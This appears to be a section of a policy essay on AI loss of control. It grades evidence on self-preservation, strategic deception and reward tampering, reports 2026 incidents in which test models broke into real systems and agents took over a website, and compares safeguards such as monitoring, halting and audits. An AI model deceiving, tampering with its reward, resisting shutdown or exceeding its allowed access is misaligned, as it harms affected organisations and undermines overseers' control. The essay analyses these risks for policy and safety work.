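| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
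| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to reach a goal) | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The study counts add up to more than 19 because some studies tested several properties. The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" summarises the table. Nobody has a tested model of how the eight properties would combine, so Uuk and colleagues did not try to calculate a total.

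The verdict rates the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true. A blurred X-ray is weak evidence of a fracture, even if the patient fell off a roof and very probably broke a bone.

Most of the low grades reflect artificial experiments. In many of the deception studies, for example, researchers told the model to pursue a goal or strongly nudged it towards one, so the results don't show how often a model would deceive people without such prompting. Uuk and colleagues cite a warning from Summerfield and others that research on scheming could repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists read too much into apes' use of sign language. One of the reward-hacking studies is harder to dismiss. Models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at occasionally tampered with their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. The tampering occurred in fewer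 than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it.

The review could overstate or understate the risk. Influential studies tend to report striking results, which should make the evidence look stronger than it is. But the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a lot since then. Responsible experiments can also be only so realistic, since no careful researcher would release a model onto the open internet to see how far it could spread. Evidence about the most dangerous abilities may therefore stay weak until something goes wrong.

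Uuk and colleagues left out passive and delegated routes, so their review can't show whether active loss of control has better support than accumulated delegation. Their method can still be applied informally to correlated error. The evidence that different models share errors would probably get a better grade than most of the evidence in their table, but the evidence that shared errors cause large-scale damage would not. Both fields are weakest on external validity.

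### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests, and they also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The same month, Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

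An earlier case became public in September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported allegations that thousands of OpenAI's agents had ignored instructions in May and taken control of a German website. A European Commission spokesman said it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost".

Unlike the laboratory studies, these cases involved damage to real organisations. But they are an imperfect guide to ordinary use, because the tests at both companies asked models to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic judged its models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or coordinated with other agents. However, when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, the model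 still attacked, so its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour.

The scale by Stix and others begins with "deviation", followed by "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but can still be interrupted. "Strict" loss of control is severe and hard to interrupt. The incidents in the tests look like deviation, or at most bounded loss of control. OpenAI was able to pause some of its development for two weeks in August, its first such pause over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

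The Anthropic cases were also organisational failures. All four cases the company eventually found came from tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. This resembles correlated error, because problems with several models arose through one supplier.

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal cases that month or in January. But the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents that happen during a company's own tests. The Act may therefore not cover the best-known cases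 of models breaking out, even though critics complain that such laws concentrate on rogue models.

### Which safeguards help against which risk?

The ratings below are rough, because almost nobody has measured how well these safeguards work for AI.

| Safeguard | Against a rogue model | Against diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Helps | Helps a little |
| Incident reporting | Helps, except perhaps in the worst cases | Helps if small losses count |
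| Authority to halt a system | Helps if someone uses it in time | Helps a little |
| Maintained human fallback | Helps | Helps |
| Outside audit | Helps | Helps within one organisation |
| Model diversity | Mixed | Helps with correlated error |
| Sector-wide stress tests | Limits the damage | Helps |

**Tests before release** can detect dangerous abilities. Uuk and colleagues recommend watching what models do over asking them about themselves, because a model may have memorised the right answers. But the test incidents of 2026 happened before release, so testing has to be safe too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a company continues certain frontier training. Ideally these would become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

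Such documents would do little to help the housing office, whose software could pass every test. Testers could help with correlated error by giving ten popular models the same questions and publishing how often the models make the same mistakes. The testers would still need to find out who relies on each model.

**Incident reporting** is already in use, and OpenAI has sent the Commission a report about the German website. Uuk and colleagues warn that reporting may fail in the worst cases of lost control, where people might be unable to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it. With diffuse harm, each incident seems too small to report. Suppose 50 councils each notice one odd housing decision involving a family with a disabled child. No council would call its own case serious, but an office that received all 50 reports could spot the shared fault. To get those reports, the office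 would need a low reporting threshold and a form short enough for a busy clerk to fill in.

**Authority to halt a system** is most useful against a rogue model. OpenAI says it can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But Carlucci and colleagues found two ways the order could come too late at their hypothetical AI company. The warning might be slow to reach the person in charge, or the company's own procedure might delay the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after it has finished, by which time the company may already have added the agent's code to its systems.

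Such authority would do little for the housing office, where a halt would take seconds but training new staff would take months.

**Maintained human fallback** means keeping enough people who can do the work without AI. It is the obvious remedy for accumulated delegation, and it also makes it easier to halt a rogue model. Suppose a hospital schedules its operating theatres with an AI system, and the developer discovers on a Monday that the model has been hiding some of its actions. If staff can draw up a schedule by hand, the hospital can switch the system off and postpone a few operations. If nobody can, managers will ask whether it is safe to wait until the weekend. A diffuse problem, the lack of human skill, then determines how long a rogue model keeps running.

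Maintaining a fallback is expensive because employers have to pay people to practise skills they seldom use. Governments could reasonably require it for hospitals, payments and benefits, but not for writing advertisements.

Outside audits help with both risks if auditors look at how an organisation works over time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's activity a company monitors, how quickly people act on warnings, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to cover, and how many exceptions to the rules have built up. A council could track similar figures, such as the share of rankings that clerks check and the number of staff who could rank applicants unaided.

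Publishing all these figures could help attackers, so Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing a summary and giving the full data in confidence to a designated auditor. The auditor would need legal powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission sent its October requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But even a good audit of one lender would not reveal that 39 others were rejecting the same people.

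**Model diversity** is meant to address that problem. Buying models from several companies probably helps less than it seems to, because models from different companies share many of their errors. Diversity could either help or hurt against a rogue model. A company could monitor one developer's model with another developer's, which might detect problems that a model from the first developer would miss. But having more frontier developers also means there are more laboratories where containment could fail.

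Sector-wide stress tests examine what would happen if many organisations faced the same failure at once. They suit correlated error because the supervisor can see all the lenders together. They can show how far the damage from an escaped model would spread, though they can't stop the escape. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* draws on a 2018 scheme by Avin and others that classifies global catastrophes by the critical systems affected, how the harm spreads, and how prevention fails. A power company that rehearses losing its main AI supplier for a week learns about the first two, whether the cause is a rogue model, a criminal or a bankruptcy.

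### Is "loss of control" one problem or two?

Some researchers would not separate the two risks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* borrows its methods from safety-critical industries, as Carlucci and colleagues do. In this approach, a controller is supposed to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident means that control failed somewhere. The controller can be a person, a company or a machine.

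Some of the hazards that Carlucci and colleagues found with these methods would be easy to miss in tests of a model. When their hypothetical company upgrades its AI agent, the new model's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one. The agent also explains its own code, and a human who reads the explanation before the code tends to check whether the two match rather than whether the code is safe. Over months, the agent writes more and more of the company's tests and documents, so if it has a consistent blind spot, the tests meant to catch its mistakes will share it.

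Chin and colleagues extend the idea to all of society. They think people need four things to be in control: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of observing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way; and compatible goals among everyone involved. AI can damage any of the four. It might, for instance, flood a court with more fake evidence than its judges can handle.

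Under the broader definition, the housing office has lost much of its control. It stopped observing when the clerk stopped checking, and it lost capacity when trained staff left and were not replaced. The Anthropic tests had a similar problem with observation, because the company wrongly believed that a system was isolated. In both cases, people relied on a safeguard that had stopped working, so both call for regular checks on whether safeguards still work. The broader definition therefore usefully connects active loss of control with accumulated delegation.

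Its breadth is still a problem for regulators, since Chin and colleagues' examples include an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount against company policy. They reply that control comes in degrees, so it is always necessary to ask who has lost it and at what level. But a minister would still have to decide which losses justify a law.

A broader definition should be judged by whether it leads to a safeguard that people would otherwise have missed. Carlucci and colleagues' work passes this test for a single organisation. Their list of things to measure is practical and applies to slow decline as well as sudden failure. But they limited their analysis to one AI developer, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* does not fully address groups of AI agents or systems with no single controller, such as a lending market. The engineering methods therefore offer little guidance so far on correlated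 error, and less on market power.

The method that Carlucci and colleagues used to study gradual decline is also of limited use for studying rogue models. It assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it can't represent a model that deliberately works around its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues also haven't confirmed that any of these hazards occurs at a real company. Their work complements tests for deception but can't replace them.

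### Where the trade-offs are real

Governments can cover both risks with one law on incident reports, but an expert working on one risk has less time for the other. Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff who all test frontier models for dangerous behaviour. Moving ten of them to study shared errors would slow the frontier tests but would probably still be worthwhile, because the first ten people to work on a neglected subject tend to learn more than the last ten to join a crowded one. The same argument would support hiring testers for loss of control at an institute that studied only bias.

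Legislators face a similar limit on their time. A single bill could give a regulator general powers to demand documents, order audits and collect incident reports. Agreeing on these powers once would save time, but the bill would still have to define which harms they apply to, and legislators would argue about that. A longer list of harms also gives more companies a reason to oppose the bill. When time runs out, legislators may keep only the harms that were in the news that month. In 2026 that would favour escaping models, though another financial crisis might shift attention to lending.

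The hardest conflict is over safeguards that reduce the number of AI developers. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that this will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models, but gives no data.

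A percentage cost does not favour large companies by itself. At 20%, a developer that spends $1 billion on such work would pay $200 million for monitoring, and one that spends $50 million would pay $10 million. Fixed costs are a bigger burden for small developers. If each developer also needed a $15 million team to respond to alarms day and night, the team would cost the equivalent of 1.5% of the large developer's spending on the work and 30% of the small one's.

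If a rule led small developers to give up, regulators would have fewer laboratories to inspect, which would make rogue models easier to guard against. But thousands of businesses would then depend on even fewer suppliers, so a flaw in one model would affect more of them.

Governments could avoid some of this by paying for shared testing facilities. OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Smaller developers would not have to build everything themselves, although taxpayers would cover part of private companies' safety costs. The facilities would also need more than one kind of test, because a mistake in a test that every developer relied on could let the same dangerous behaviour through at all of them.
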